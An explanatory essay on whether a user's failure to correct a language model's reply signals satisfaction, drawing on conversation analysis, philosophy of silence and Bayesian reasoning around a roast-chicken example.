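# Does a User's Silence Mean Satisfaction? Reading Missing Corrections in Conversations with Language Models

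## What a missing correction can mean

People who use a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude often go straight on to their next question without a word about the reply they have just read. A missing correction is a next message of this kind: one that neither corrects, questions nor objects to the model's previous reply. It looks like approval, and both the model and its developer may take it for approval. The model goes on building on what it wrote. The developer, reading stored conversations later, counts the reply as a success. The problem is older than the technology, since scholars of conversation dispute whether silence amounts to acceptance even between two people in the same room. ("Silence" is shorthand here. The user has normally typed something, just nothing about the flaw.)

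The term "repair" comes from the study of ordinary talk, where it means any practice by which people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, such as asking "Who?" or restarting a sentence. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes a minimal sequence in which repair happens. One person says something, the other's response shows how they understood it, and the first person can then correct that understanding. In a chat, these three steps are the user's request, the model's reply and the user's next message. A missing correction is a next message in which the user could have corrected the model but did not.

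Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know they share. It grows piece by piece as each takes up what the other has said. Abbaschian (2026) points out in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* that errors can get into it the same way, because people readily take silence for agreement.

In computing, implicit feedback is information about a reply's quality that a developer draws from what users say or do next, without asking them for a rating. The term's scope varies between papers. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, reserve it for behaviour such as clicks and skips, and class a stated correction as explicit feedback. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) counts even a plain "no" in the user's next message as implicit, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM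 Dialogues* (2025) also looks for implicit feedback in the wording of users' messages. The wider sense, which includes what users write, is the useful one here.

### One exchange, eight explanations

Suppose a user asks how to roast a chicken. The model recommends 200 °C for an hour and twenty minutes, on the unstated assumption that the oven has no fan. The user's oven has a fan, so it should be set about 20 degrees lower. The user's next message asks which vegetables would go well with the chicken. Any of the following could explain the missing correction.

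- The user is satisfied. This one roasts everything at 200 °C, fan or no fan, and only wanted to know how long.
- The reply is good enough. The user sees that the temperature is high, expects a rather dark bird, and doesn't mind.
- The user missed the error. "I don't check every line," one of the people whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed told them.
- The user cannot judge. Someone who has never heard that fan ovens need a lower setting has nothing to object to. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, use the name "confidence trap" for conversations where the model gives a wrong answer with complete assurance and the user accepts it.
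- The user is being polite. Telling others that they are wrong threatens their standing, and people avoid it. How much of this courtesy extends to software is unclear. Abbaschian describes an experiment by Corti and Gillespie (2016) in which people began repair less often when they knew that a machine had produced the words. If politeness were the main brake, one would expect them to correct the machine more freely.
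- Correcting costs too much. The user would have to work out what went wrong and put it into words, and several of the interviewees found that hard. One held back for a different reason, "because I'm also learning from its response". Some inexperienced users had not known that they could give feedback at all.
- The user fixed it alone, by turning the dial to 180. "I accept a sub-optimal reply and fix it manually," said another interviewee, who found this faster than more prompting.
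- The user has given up on the point. One interviewee stops offering feedback once a model has got basic things wrong more than twice. Such a person may still ask about vegetables.

Sharma and colleagues interviewed sixteen people, eleven of them experienced users from large technology companies and universities. The interviews establish that these motives exist, but the sample is far too small to estimate how common each one is.

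Abbaschian cites Linell's distinction between misunderstandings that are overt (participants recognise them at once), covert (they recognise them later) and latent (they never recognise them). The chicken conversation could contain any of these, because the transcript would be the same whether the user noticed the mistake immediately and quietly turned down the dial or served a burnt dinner and never knew why.

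### Understanding, acceptance, satisfaction and correctness

"The user was fine with it" can mean several things. The user may have understood the reply, including the 200 °C and the eighty minutes. They may have accepted it, meaning they treated it as settled for the conversation, whether or not they liked or believed it. They may have been satisfied, meaning they judged that the reply met the need behind their request. The reply may also have been right.

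Most combinations of these are possible. The user who turns the dial to 180 has understood the reply and, as far as the conversation shows, accepted it, but isn't satisfied with it. The user who has never heard of the difference is satisfied with a wrong reply, at least at first. Potts and Sudhof describe a related case, the "silent mismatch", in which the model addresses a different need from the user's, but plausibly enough that neither side remarks on it.

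Some of the eight explanations are therefore compatible with satisfaction but don't allow a developer to conclude that the answer was correct. For example, a user who missed an error was content with a wrong answer, so a developer would be right to read that user's silence as satisfaction but wrong to read it as confirmation of the answer.

Formal work sometimes deliberately treats acceptance as success. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), the user has a hidden target, such as a flight leaving no earlier than 6 p.m., and the assistant narrows down the candidates by interpreting each answer. The interaction counts as a success if the user accepts the assistant's final proposal. This simplification is reasonable for a theory about locating errors after a user has rejected something. But a tired traveller might accept a 5 p.m. flight because explaining again is too much trouble, and counting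 that as a success would be a mistake.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing people's satisfaction with true answers, false answers and refusals. Each of 599 American participants read answers to eighteen general-knowledge questions and rated their satisfaction with each on a five-point scale. Some answers were true and some were deliberately false, and four of the five groups also saw refusals. Participants rated true answers about three quarters of a point higher than false ones, but they preferred false answers to refusals by a wide margin. Bare refusals averaged only about 1.2. The same people rated the false answers about 0.8 of a point less accurate than the true ones, so a person can doubt an answer and still be happier with it than with an honest refusal. However, the researchers chose the questions and participants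 didn't have to act on the answers. People may care more about truth when they do.

### Inference during the conversation and inference from logs

A model in the middle of a conversation has only one user and a few turns to go on. It has to make a practical decision about whether to keep using the 200 °C figure to work out when the carrots should go in. The user's acceptance of the figure may be enough for that. The model can also ask, though when asking is worth the interruption is a separate question.

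The developer reads the conversation afterwards, along with many thousands of others. Seeing the later messages helps, since a complaint may appear six messages after the reply. But the developer usually can't ask the user anything, has to judge the reply rather than decide what to do next, and must write one labelling rule for all users.

Rules for labelling user satisfaction differ on the silent cases. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which deals with programmers' messages to an AI assistant, labels "smooth continuation to a subsequent step" as satisfied and an unrelated question as "cannot judge". A question about vegetables could be either the next step of the same meal or a new topic, so its label can change even when the user's state of mind is the same. The sample message for smooth continuation also begins with the word "Perfect", so it contains praise and doesn't test the silent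 case. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, the prompt for classifying users' reactions lists "simply move on to the next stage" as a sign of positive feedback, but it also includes an instruction to lean towards negative when a message sounds neutral.

A user's next message may reveal little more about their satisfaction than the reply it follows. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested this on conversations that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, had collected from people who went back through their own recent chats and marked the replies that had dissatisfied them. The task was to rank the users' next messages so that those following a marked reply came first. A random ranking would score 17.8%, the share of such messages in the data. The best score from the user's message alone was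 33.1%, and the same small language model scored 32.0% when given only the reply. The test used just 824 messages, from the GPT-3.5 period, and the scores varied a good deal between random splits of the data. Still, some of those messages were complaints, and the task would presumably be harder without them.

Users who leave send no next message from which a correction could be missing. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists abandonment among the signs of dissatisfaction with conversational systems, and Potts and Sudhof use the category "the walkaway" for users who stop without a resolution. But people also leave because they got what they came for. Users who leave can also be overlooked. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, counts users who start over only if they do so within the same chat, and does not capture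 those who left. Kim and colleagues found that about 34% of responses to a dissatisfying reply involved no attempt to put it right, but that category includes both people who ended the conversation and people who carried on. One person who quit explained that there was "no common understanding" and that they did not want to explain further. An estimate of how often dissatisfied users carry on without correcting the model should therefore exclude those who left.

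### What one silence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, puts the explanations on a common scale. The rule is simplest to use with odds instead of probabilities. A 70% chance that the user is satisfied is odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3.

posterior odds of satisfaction = prior odds × P(no correction | satisfied) / P(no correction | dissatisfied)

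The prior odds are how likely satisfaction was, compared with dissatisfaction, before the next message arrived. P(no correction | satisfied) is the share of satisfied users who send no correction, and P(no correction | dissatisfied) is the same share among dissatisfied users. The first share divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Silence is strong evidence of satisfaction when this ratio is large and no evidence when it is 1, however often silence occurs.

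The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves. The prior is 70%, and 95% of satisfied users send no correction. The other 5% are content overall but mention some small slip. Only the behaviour of the dissatisfied users changes from row to row.

| Dissatisfied users who stay silent | Likelihood ratio | Chance of satisfaction after one silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 96% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 79% |
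| 90% | 1.06 | 71% |

In the first row, nearly everyone with a complaint voices it, so silence is close to an endorsement. In the last row, silence moves the estimate by only one point. Satisfied users behave the same way in every row, so a developer can't tell which row applies by studying them. With these numbers, about 70% of all users are silent in the first row and about 94% in the last, so a missing complaint is the weakest evidence of satisfaction in the log with the fewest complaints.

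A correction, by contrast, is informative even in the middle row, where 5% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied users correct the model. A correction lowers the chance that a user is satisfied from 70% to about 23%, while silence raises it only to 79%.

The formula also works for correctness, with "right" and "wrong" in place of "satisfied" and "dissatisfied". Unnoticed errors then move to the denominator. Suppose users overlook half of all wrong replies and say nothing about 60% of the errors they do notice. They then stay silent after 80% of wrong replies. If 70% of all replies are right and users stay silent after 95% of those, one silence raises the chance that a reply is right from 70% to only about 73%.

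### Why repeated silence adds less than it seems

As the conversation continues, the model gives temperatures for the carrots, the potatoes, the stuffing and a crumble, always for an oven without a fan, and the user never mentions it. The user has now been silent about the same flaw for five turns, which can easily seem enough to show what the silence means.

Five silent turns in a row would be strong evidence that a user is satisfied if the turns were independent. Using the middle row's figures, a satisfied user would stay silent for all five with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and a dissatisfied user, who stays silent 60% of the time, would do so with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The ratio is close to 10, which would raise a 70% prior probability of satisfaction to 96%.

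But the five silences come from the same person, so they aren't independent. Suppose that dissatisfied users come in two equal groups, one that stays silent 30% of the time and one that stays silent 90% of the time. The average is still 60%, so the result for a single turn doesn't change. Over five turns, however, only about 0.2% of the first group never object (0.3⁵), compared with 59% of the second (0.9⁵). Across both groups, about 30% of dissatisfied users stay silent throughout, not the 8% that the independent calculation gave. The likelihood ratio falls to 2.6 and the probability that the user is satisfied falls to about 86%, roughly what two independent silences would give.

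A sixth silence would add almost nothing. By then nearly every dissatisfied user who is still silent belongs to the reticent group, so each further silence multiplies the odds of satisfaction by only 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. The single standing flaw makes repeated silence even less informative, because someone who overlooked the missing fan the first time will probably overlook it the fifth time, and someone who is used to taking off 20 degrees has no new reason to bring it up.

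Real users do seem to differ this much. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to annotate about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations for failures and for the user's skill with AI. Among the least skilled users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, meaning that the user gave no sign of a problem. Among the most skilled, the figure was 22.1%. These percentages can't go straight into the formula because they describe failures identified by an AI annotator, many of which the user may never have noticed, rather than dissatisfaction the user felt. Part of the gap also comes from the method, because the annotator counted passive acceptance of replies as a mark of low skill. Even after a generous discount for this, the gap is large.

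Knowing whether a user tends to speak up helps more than observing a sixth silence. A user who objected earlier to the cooking time, or to the tone of a reply, has shown a willingness to speak up. If that places the user in the outspoken group, a single silence raises the chance of satisfaction from 70% to 88%, slightly higher than it would be after five silences from an unfamiliar user.

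## Theories of when silence counts as acceptance

A missing correction is weaker evidence of satisfaction when more dissatisfied users stay silent. Philosophers and psychologists of language have studied the related question of what a speaker may assume when nobody objects.

### The default view

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1978) argued that an assertion adds its content to what the participants take for granted unless someone rejects it. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) illustrate the idea with an example in which Ann tells Bob that she is leaving. Unless Bob objects, both can treat her leaving as an established fact, even if he doesn't acknowledge what she said.

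A set of possible worlds makes this exact. It contains every way things might be that fits what the participants jointly take for granted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty and Barney agree that the day will be dry but haven't settled whether it will be warm enough to swim, so their set contains both warm and cold worlds. When Betty reads the forecast and tells Barney that it will be warm enough, the cold worlds drop out, and on Stalnaker's view they stay out unless Barney objects. A recipe is closer to a proposal than to an assertion, but the same principle applies. In *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue*, a computational account that draws on Stalnaker, an accepted assertion becomes a mutual belief and an accepted proposal becomes a mutual intention.

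David Lewis, another philosopher, extended the default to things that nobody says. Someone who says "Even Connie has read *Ulysses*" assumes that other people have read the novel and that Connie was an unlikely reader. A listener who had never thought about Connie's reading will usually accept both assumptions and carry on. Lewis's rule of accommodation, quoted in Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002), holds that if a remark requires a presupposition that the conversation lacks, making the remark creates it, other things being equal and "within certain limits". Stalnaker traces this to ordinary reasoning. Suppose Alice says that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob has heard her, and both expect each other to speak appropriately, so it is now plain to both that Alice takes her having a sister as shared knowledge. Bob has little reason to doubt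 that she has one, since people generally know whether they have sisters.

Treating silence as acceptance by default saves a lot of talk. Most remarks are unobjectionable, so listeners need to speak up only when they object. Speakers needn't wait for confirmation after every sentence or list every background fact before they begin.

The view also doesn't require a silent listener to believe what was said. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Stalnaker distinguishes accepting something from believing it. To accept something is to treat it as true, as people also do with working hypotheses. People normally believe what they accept, but the view still holds if a user goes along with 200 °C while privately doubting it.

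The model's figure of 200 °C suits an oven without a fan, so by Lewis's rule a user who doesn't question it may also have accepted, as part of the common ground, that the oven has no fan. Bob can take Alice's word about her sister because Alice is the authority on that subject, but the user is the authority on the user's own oven. A user who doesn't know that the figure depends on the type of oven won't realise that there is an assumption to dispute.

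### Looking for signs of understanding

The psychologists Clark and Schaefer object that the default leaves too much to chance. Suppose Ann says "She's leaving" and means that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may be distracted and miss it, hear "She's sleeping", think of Diane instead of Connie, or suppose that Connie is leaving her husband. In any of these cases he may see nothing to object to, and his view of their common ground then diverges from Ann's. Clark and Brennan (1991) conclude more generally in *Grounding in Communication* that speakers who looked only for negative evidence (signs that someone has misheard or misunderstood them) would often accept things with little justification. People also look for positive evidence (signs that the listener has understood).

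In Clark and Schaefer's model, speaker and listeners try to reach the grounding criterion, the mutual belief that the listeners have understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes. They do this in two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance, assuming that evidence of a certain strength will be enough to show that the listener has understood. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives that evidence or signals trouble, depending on how well they seem to have understood, which can differ from one part of the utterance to the next. The model's examples come from the London-Lund corpus, a large collection of British conversations that researchers recorded secretly in and around universities.

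- State 0: the listener didn't notice that the speaker said anything.
- State 1: the listener noticed, but didn't hear it correctly.
- State 2: the listener heard the words correctly, but didn't understand what the speaker meant.
- State 3: the listener understood what the speaker meant.

In one recording, a man asks another "how much does Norman get off". The other man says "pardon", which puts him in state 1. The first man repeats the question, and the other replies "oh, only Friday and Monday". By saying "oh", he claims to be in state 3, and his answer supports the claim because it is about days off. An answer of six hundred pounds a month would have revealed a misunderstanding. The asker could still have objected that the answer was beside the point, so the two men can be sure that the question was understood only once he has let the answer stand.

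When a user's next message doesn't correct the model's reply, it therefore signals that the model understood the user's request, which was itself a presentation. The message also begins the acceptance phase for the reply. Clark and Schaefer list five forms of positive evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column applies them to the roast chicken example.

| Form of evidence | In talk | In the chat about the chicken |
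|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | The listener keeps looking at the speaker | The model can't observe it |
| Relevant next contribution | The listener answers the question | A question about when the carrots should go in |
| Acknowledgement | "Uh huh" | "OK" |
| Demonstration | A paraphrase | "So a hot oven for a bit under an hour and a half" |
| Display | Repeating the words exactly | "200 °C, an hour and twenty minutes" |

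Speakers want more evidence when more is at stake. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, since one wrong digit would have made it useless. But if every acknowledgement needed its own acknowledgement, no exchange would ever end. Clark and Schaefer propose that this doesn't happen because people expect each piece of evidence to be weaker than the one before. In one exchange, a speaker gives a book's identification number, "F six two", and the listener repeats it exactly. The first speaker confirms the repetition with "yes", and the listener ends the exchange with "thanks very much".

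Moving on without acknowledging an answer is an ordinary way to finish an exchange. In an analysis that Clark and Schaefer cite, 41% of answers in the London-Lund conversations received a follow-up such as "m", and the other 59% did not. A user who reads a reply and types the next question without a "thanks" is behaving much like the speakers who gave no follow-up.

On this model, such a user also gives positive evidence through what they say next. Clark and Brennan call a relevant next turn "ordinarily an excellent piece of positive evidence". In another of the recordings, someone asks how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry, hears "about a hundred miles", and concludes that a person living in London would have been closer. In saying so, the questioner passes up the chance to query the answer, treats it as an answer, and shows part of what they took from it.

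### Understanding without agreement

The evidence is excellent only for understanding. In Clark and Schaefer's vocabulary, "accepting" an utterance means accepting it as understood, which is narrower than treating it as settled. In an example from Clark and Brennan, one speaker asks "Did you know mother had been drinking", and the other answers that they don't think she had been drinking at all. The answer is relevant and shows perfect understanding, but it rejects the assumption behind the question.

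Even understanding isn't certain, because listeners give evidence only that they believe they have understood. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching his five-year-old son a game. The boy thinks he has understood an instruction, but the father still has doubts and keeps testing him. A user who is new to cooking may be as confident as the boy but have nobody to test their understanding.

Suppose the user's next message is "Since it takes eighty minutes, when should the carrots go in?" The user has read the cooking time, understood it and used it, so the model has good grounds for treating the eighty minutes as settled. But the message is evidence only about the part of the reply that the user took up. A user who had already turned the dial to 180 could send the same message, and it doesn't show whether the user likes the recipe.

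Now suppose the next message is "How do I get red wine out of a tablecloth?" Clark and Schaefer discuss a recording in which a teacher is describing a pupil who used to attend Gordonstoun, a Scottish boarding school, and the listener asks "what's his name then Charlie". The teacher goes on to describe some other pupils, and the question drops out of the conversation. Clark and Schaefer conclude that acceptance requires a relevant next contribution, not merely a move to something else. The cases differ, because a question calls for an answer, whereas someone who has just received a recipe is free to move on. The user may simply have finished with the chicken. But the tablecloth message doesn't build on anything in the reply, so it adds no evidence of acceptance beyond what the default view already relied on, which is that the user had a chance to object and didn't.

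The question about vegetables from the original conversation falls somewhere between the two, because it is about the same dinner but doesn't rely on the temperature or the time.

Clark and Brennan also explain why people don't offer more evidence than they do. By their principle of least collaborative effort, participants try to minimise the work they jointly do from the start of a contribution to its mutual acceptance. That work varies with the medium. Typing "OK" means sending a whole message, which takes more work than nodding across a table. A correction takes still more, since the user has to word it, send it and read a new reply, so a user who can fix the problem by turning a dial has little reason to bother. But typed text stays on the screen, where users can reread it, so they are less likely than Bob to have missed the words altogether, although someone who skims may still be in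 state 0 for the sentence about the temperature.

"Well enough for current purposes" refers to the purposes of the people talking. The user needs to understand the recipe well enough to make dinner. A developer who reads the log to judge whether the recipe was good has a different purpose, and may need much stronger evidence than the user had reason to give.

### Is there a duty to object?

In *Assertion, Silence, and the norms of public reaction*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg defends a presumption that a hearer's silence after an assertion indicates acceptance. The presumption gives way in some circumstances, but where it holds, a hearer who rejects the assertion is under pressure to signal their disagreement.

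Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, sets out the fuller argument of Goldberg's 2020 book *Conversational Pressure*. The argument starts from Paul Grice's description of conversation as a cooperative activity with a common purpose. Speakers may expect their listeners to cooperate. A listener who silently rejects a claim isn't cooperating, because the others will proceed on a false assumption. A cooperative listener who disagrees will therefore say so, and a speaker who hears nothing may infer that the listener doesn't disagree. In Klieber's example, Charly tells Burcu that Queen's best-selling single was "Killer Queen", but Burcu knows it was "Bohemian Rhapsody". On Goldberg's account, Charly may expect a correction and, if none comes, assume that Burcu hasn't rejected the claim.

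Goldberg supports the argument with an imaginary town, Knowville, which Aikin describes in a review of *Voicing Dissent*. Everyone in Knowville who doubts an assertion says so, which makes silence perfect evidence that nobody has doubts. The probability of silence given doubt is zero, so the numerator of a likelihood ratio for doubt would be zero. A Knowviller who kept a doubt quiet would be giving others false evidence. Goldberg concedes that real communities are less reliable, and claims only that speaking up is a familiar pattern in them and that a weaker pressure to do so remains.

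The norm against silent rejection has three versions. In the weakest, silence may indicate only that the listener hasn't rejected the claim. In the next, it may indicate that the listener has accepted it. In the strongest, which applies where people are trying to exchange reliable information, it may indicate that the listener believes it. Even the strongest version doesn't establish satisfaction, because a user can believe that a chicken takes eighty minutes at 200 °C and still have wanted something quicker.

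Goldberg cites proverbs in ten languages, and organisations that treat a proposal as adopted if nobody objects, as evidence that people read silence this way. He also cites psychological work suggesting that people accept what they hear by default and that rejecting it takes extra effort. This work may weaken his case as much as it supports it, because if people accept what they hear before evaluating it, a listener's silence may mean only that they haven't evaluated it.

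Goldberg allows two kinds of exception to the presumption that silence means acceptance. The exchange may not be a cooperative conversation, as when a stranger on a train won't stop talking. Or the listener may have stronger reasons to keep quiet than to object, because objecting would be difficult, improper or dangerous, or because the matter is too trivial. Oppression can also defeat the presumption, since it can leave people unable or afraid to speak.

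Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, replies that these exceptions are the norm. A prisoner may not dare to contradict a guard, nor an untenured academic a tenured colleague. Even equals hold back some objections. Parents keep quiet so that their teenagers will keep listening to them, and colleagues in meetings choose which points to contest. Others are shy, tired, or thinking about a sick relative. Lackey argues that an exception should be something unusual, but at least one of these influences is present in every conversation. Objecting is often "a luxury". *The Duty to Object* (2018) instead defends an imperfect duty, one that leaves people some freedom about when to fulfil it, as with giving to charity. If that is right, a single silence needn't breach the duty, and a speaker can infer little from it.

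Lackey also stresses that the reasons for silence are hidden: "I hardly know when my own family members are preoccupied." This is the more damaging objection for anyone who has to draw conclusions from silence, because an exception can't prevent a wrong inference if the speaker can't detect when it applies.

Goldberg answers in *Silence Misinterpreted* that the presumption can survive all this, and that it even helps to explain the wrong done to people who can't speak freely. Powerful speakers who assume that the norm is in force take frightened people's silence for consent. This answer is somewhat persuasive as an account of what speakers may presume. But a speaker who is entitled to the presumption can still be wrong much of the time, and a developer who wants to know how many users were content needs to know how often the presumption is wrong. Mary Kate McGowan, in an essay that Aikin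 summarises, adds that silence can help to bring harmful content into the common ground. Silence can therefore have the effects of acceptance even when the person doesn't accept what was said. For example, the model will base the timing of the carrots on 200 °C whatever the user privately thinks of the figure.

Klieber argues against the presumption using cases where silence means no. In one, Ruth announces at dinner that she and Charly are getting married, and her father looks at them for an uncomfortably long time without speaking. Nobody would take his silence as approval, and none of Goldberg's exceptions applies. Alessandra Tanesini also argues, in *Eloquent Silences*, that people can use silence to express dissent. Both philosophers mean literal silence, where someone says nothing at all. Klieber distinguishes this from silence by omission, where someone speaks but leaves out a particular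 thing, and thinks the two need different treatment.

A user's missing correction is an omission. Ruth's father communicates through his silence because everyone at the table notices it lasting, whereas a chat model usually receives only the words that the user eventually types. Klieber's counterexamples involve literal silence, so they don't apply to chat. Goldberg's norm doesn't automatically apply either, since Klieber reads it as a norm about literal silence too.

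### When the speaker is a machine

If a user owes a language model nothing, much of Goldberg's argument no longer applies. The entitlement to treat silence as acceptance depends on a practice so widespread and well known that people hold one another to it, and it is doubtful that any such practice covers chatbots. Few people would reproach a friend for leaving a chatbot uncorrected. According to Goldberg, silent rejection is wrong partly because it risks misleading the other participants, and here the only other participant is the model. A silent user may mislead the developer, and through the developer later users, but a user who doesn't know that anybody will study the log is hardly negligent towards them.

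Several of the exceptions that matter most to Lackey apply less to conversations with a model, because the model can't sack the user or take revenge, no etiquette requires silence, and the text box is always open. Authority may still apply, since Lackey counts expertise as part of social status, and a user who takes the model for an expert may defer to it as students do to teachers. Futility still applies, because users who expect the model to get it wrong again may not bother to correct it. So do triviality and tiredness, which don't depend on who the speaker is. It is also debatable whether the exchange is a cooperative conversation. The user and the model work towards the same dinner, but some users may treat a chatbot as they would a search engine, and people don't feel uncooperative when they ignore a poor search result.

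Talking to a machine thus removes many of the reasons for holding back an objection, but also the duty to voice one. We can't tell from theory alone which effect matters more. A weaker sense of duty would explain why people in Corti and Gillespie's experiment repaired misunderstandings less often with machines, but so would a low expectation that the machine would understand the correction.

Self-interest is the remaining reason for users to correct a model. Even with no obligation to do so, they will tend to correct it when they have noticed an error, know better, care about the result and find typing easier than working around the problem. If the model plans a meal for twelve and the user, who has to buy the food, goes straight on to the shopping list, then twelve is very probably acceptable, since a wrong number would have been easy to spot and would have cost them money. A wrong oven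 temperature is much easier to miss, and a user who does spot it can set the oven correctly without telling the model.

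## Recorded conversations: when people correct and when they let errors pass

Conversation analysts use recordings to find out how often people speak up when something goes wrong, a question that theory leaves open. According to the review *Conversation Analysis* (1990), their field came out of sociology in the 1960s, when Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson worked closely together.

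Conversation analysts record natural talk, such as phone calls, family dinners and group therapy sessions. They transcribe it in fine detail, marking cut-off words, overlaps and silences to a tenth of a second, then analyze it case by case. They judge how someone understood a remark by what that person did next. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, gives the example of answering "How are you?" with "Fine". The person answering has treated the other person's words as finished and as a routine question that doesn't call for a long story.

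In this way an analyst can establish which practices people use to deal with trouble in conversation, where they use them and how others respond, but not what a silent listener privately noticed. The method also doesn't always produce numbers. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) write that people correct themselves far more often than they correct each other. They base this on "casual inspection" of talk and focus on explaining how single cases add up to that pattern.

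### Where repair can begin

People can begin to repair a remark at several points, which come in a regular order. The examples are from transcripts by Schegloff and his co-authors, with the spelling tidied.

| Where repair begins | Who begins it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the same turn | The speaker | "the bell r- the doorbell rang" |
| Just after the turn | The speaker | "a different thing, the same thing" |
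| In the next turn | The listener | "Met whom?" |
| In third position, after a reply that reveals a misunderstanding | The original speaker | "No, I mean the house number" |
| In fourth position, after a further remark makes the listener think again | The listener | "Oh, you want my daddy" |

The last example comes from a boy named Phil. A civil defence director had phoned for his father, also named Phil, and had begun asking the boy about trucks. Such late repairs are rare. In *The Local Repair System in Conversation*, a summary from the early 1970s, Sacks and Schegloff (2025) report that most repair begins in the turn with the trouble, less in the next turn, and still less in the turn after that.

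In third-position repair, a speaker sees from the reply that they were misunderstood and corrects the misunderstanding, as in "No, I meant..." In one of Schegloff's recordings, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He says "Most of 'em" and starts pointing. His answer shows that he is thinking of shelters, so she tells him she means the roads, not the shelters. He says "Oh!" and, after a long pause, starts his answer again with Broadway.

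Her correction has two of the usual parts, a rejection of his understanding ("I don't mean...") and the repair itself ("I mean..."). Many such repairs start with "no", and in some the speaker accepts an apology or excuse before going on. Any part can be missing, but speakers keep to the order, and will even break off mid-sentence to insert a part they skipped.

The press officer could correct the engineer only because the engineer's answer showed the misunderstanding. Schegloff points out that to make such a correction, a speaker has to see both that the reply rests on a misunderstanding and what the misunderstanding is. A caller to a radio programme, who had lost his driving licence, told the host that he worked in a driving school. The host took him for an instructor and asked what he did at the school. The caller couldn't see the assumption behind the question, so instead of correcting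 it he said "Excuse me?" and then asked what the host meant. The caller could explain that he wasn't an instructor only after the host had spoken again.

In a chat, the user's next message is the natural place for two of these repairs. The user can ask what something in the model's reply means, which is a next-turn repair, or explain that the model misunderstood the original request, which is a third-position repair. A user who asked for a roast and got a recipe for soup can easily explain the mistake. The assumption that the oven has no fan is harder to correct, like the host's assumption about the caller, because "200 °C" doesn't reveal it.

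A misunderstanding that survives all these points may never come up again. On another radio programme, during the Vietnam War, a host and a caller were discussing both Vietnam and Korea when the caller said that American troops were "there" under the United Nations. He meant Korea, but the host thought he meant Vietnam. They ended up almost shouting, each convinced the other was badly informed. They discovered the mistake only because the caller rang back with an almanac to prove his point. Even open disagreement can leave a misunderstanding in place when people object to the wrong thing.

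### Why people seldom correct each other

Schegloff and colleagues found a pattern in conversation that they call a preference for self-correction. They use "preference" as a technical term for how conversation is organised, not for what people want. Speakers get the first chances to fix their own remarks and usually take them. Listeners rarely interrupt to point out a mistake, and they often wait a moment longer than usual after the speaker finishes, which gives the speaker another chance.

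When listeners do respond to a problem in what someone says, they mostly point it out and leave the speaker to fix it. In one recording, Ken says that somebody likes "that waiter over there". "Wait-er?" asks Al. Ken says "Waitress, sorry", and Al tells him that's better. Al evidently knew the right word, but he prompted Ken to correct himself instead of supplying it.

Speakers do correct each other outright, but they tend to soften the correction. For example, when one woman calls single beds "thin", another asks, "You mean narrow?" Other speakers present a correction as a guess or a joke. People often hear a correction as a disagreement, and speakers have particular ways of softening disagreements.

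Schegloff and colleagues explain that listeners rarely correct speakers because someone who understands a remark well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to give the response it calls for. The conversation can continue without the correction, so they respond. On this account, the listeners best able to correct an error have the least conversational need to do so. The same could easily be true of users, such as the one who turns the dial to 180 and asks about vegetables.

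The transcripts also contain plain errors that nobody repairs. A cosmetics seller describes one perfume as "the newest fragrances", and her customer says "Uh huh". People also repair things that weren't wrong, as when someone changes "bell" to "doorbell". Sacks and Schegloff conclude that error and repair are organised independently. A transcript without repairs may therefore still contain errors.

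In *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus*, Moerman found that correction in three Tai dialects is organised in the same way as in English. This is evidence against the pattern being a habit of English speakers, though cultures may still differ in which errors they let pass.

Chat might change this pattern in two ways. A chat model normally doesn't notice a user's pause and offer a correction, so the user has to type something. Users therefore lose the gentlest way of getting an error fixed, which is to wait, and may leave more errors uncorrected. But Schegloff and colleagues noticed that adults correct children more freely, and suggest that the same may hold for anyone still learning, though they had only limited material for this. If they are right, users who think of a model as a learner might correct it more readily.

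### Errors that the listener could have caught

A listener who says nothing about an error may not have known it was one, but Jefferson (2007), in *Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction*, collected cases where this explanation is hard to believe. Claire, on the phone to Sara about rearranging a bridge game, mentions that Sara has a class on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Sara says "Mm hm", and says it again when Claire changes Friday to Thursday, even though the timetable is Sara's own. In another call, a woman complains to her son about the gardener they share, who comes "twice a week with you and twice a week with me". He starts to answer, she changes the second "week" to "month", and he starts the same answer again.

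Jefferson suggests that by repeating their first response, Sara and the son treat both the error and their failure to correct it as unimportant. She thinks people who have to explain such a failure typically say "I knew what you meant". She finds this excuse plausible but also absurd, because nobody can correct a slip without knowing what the other person meant.

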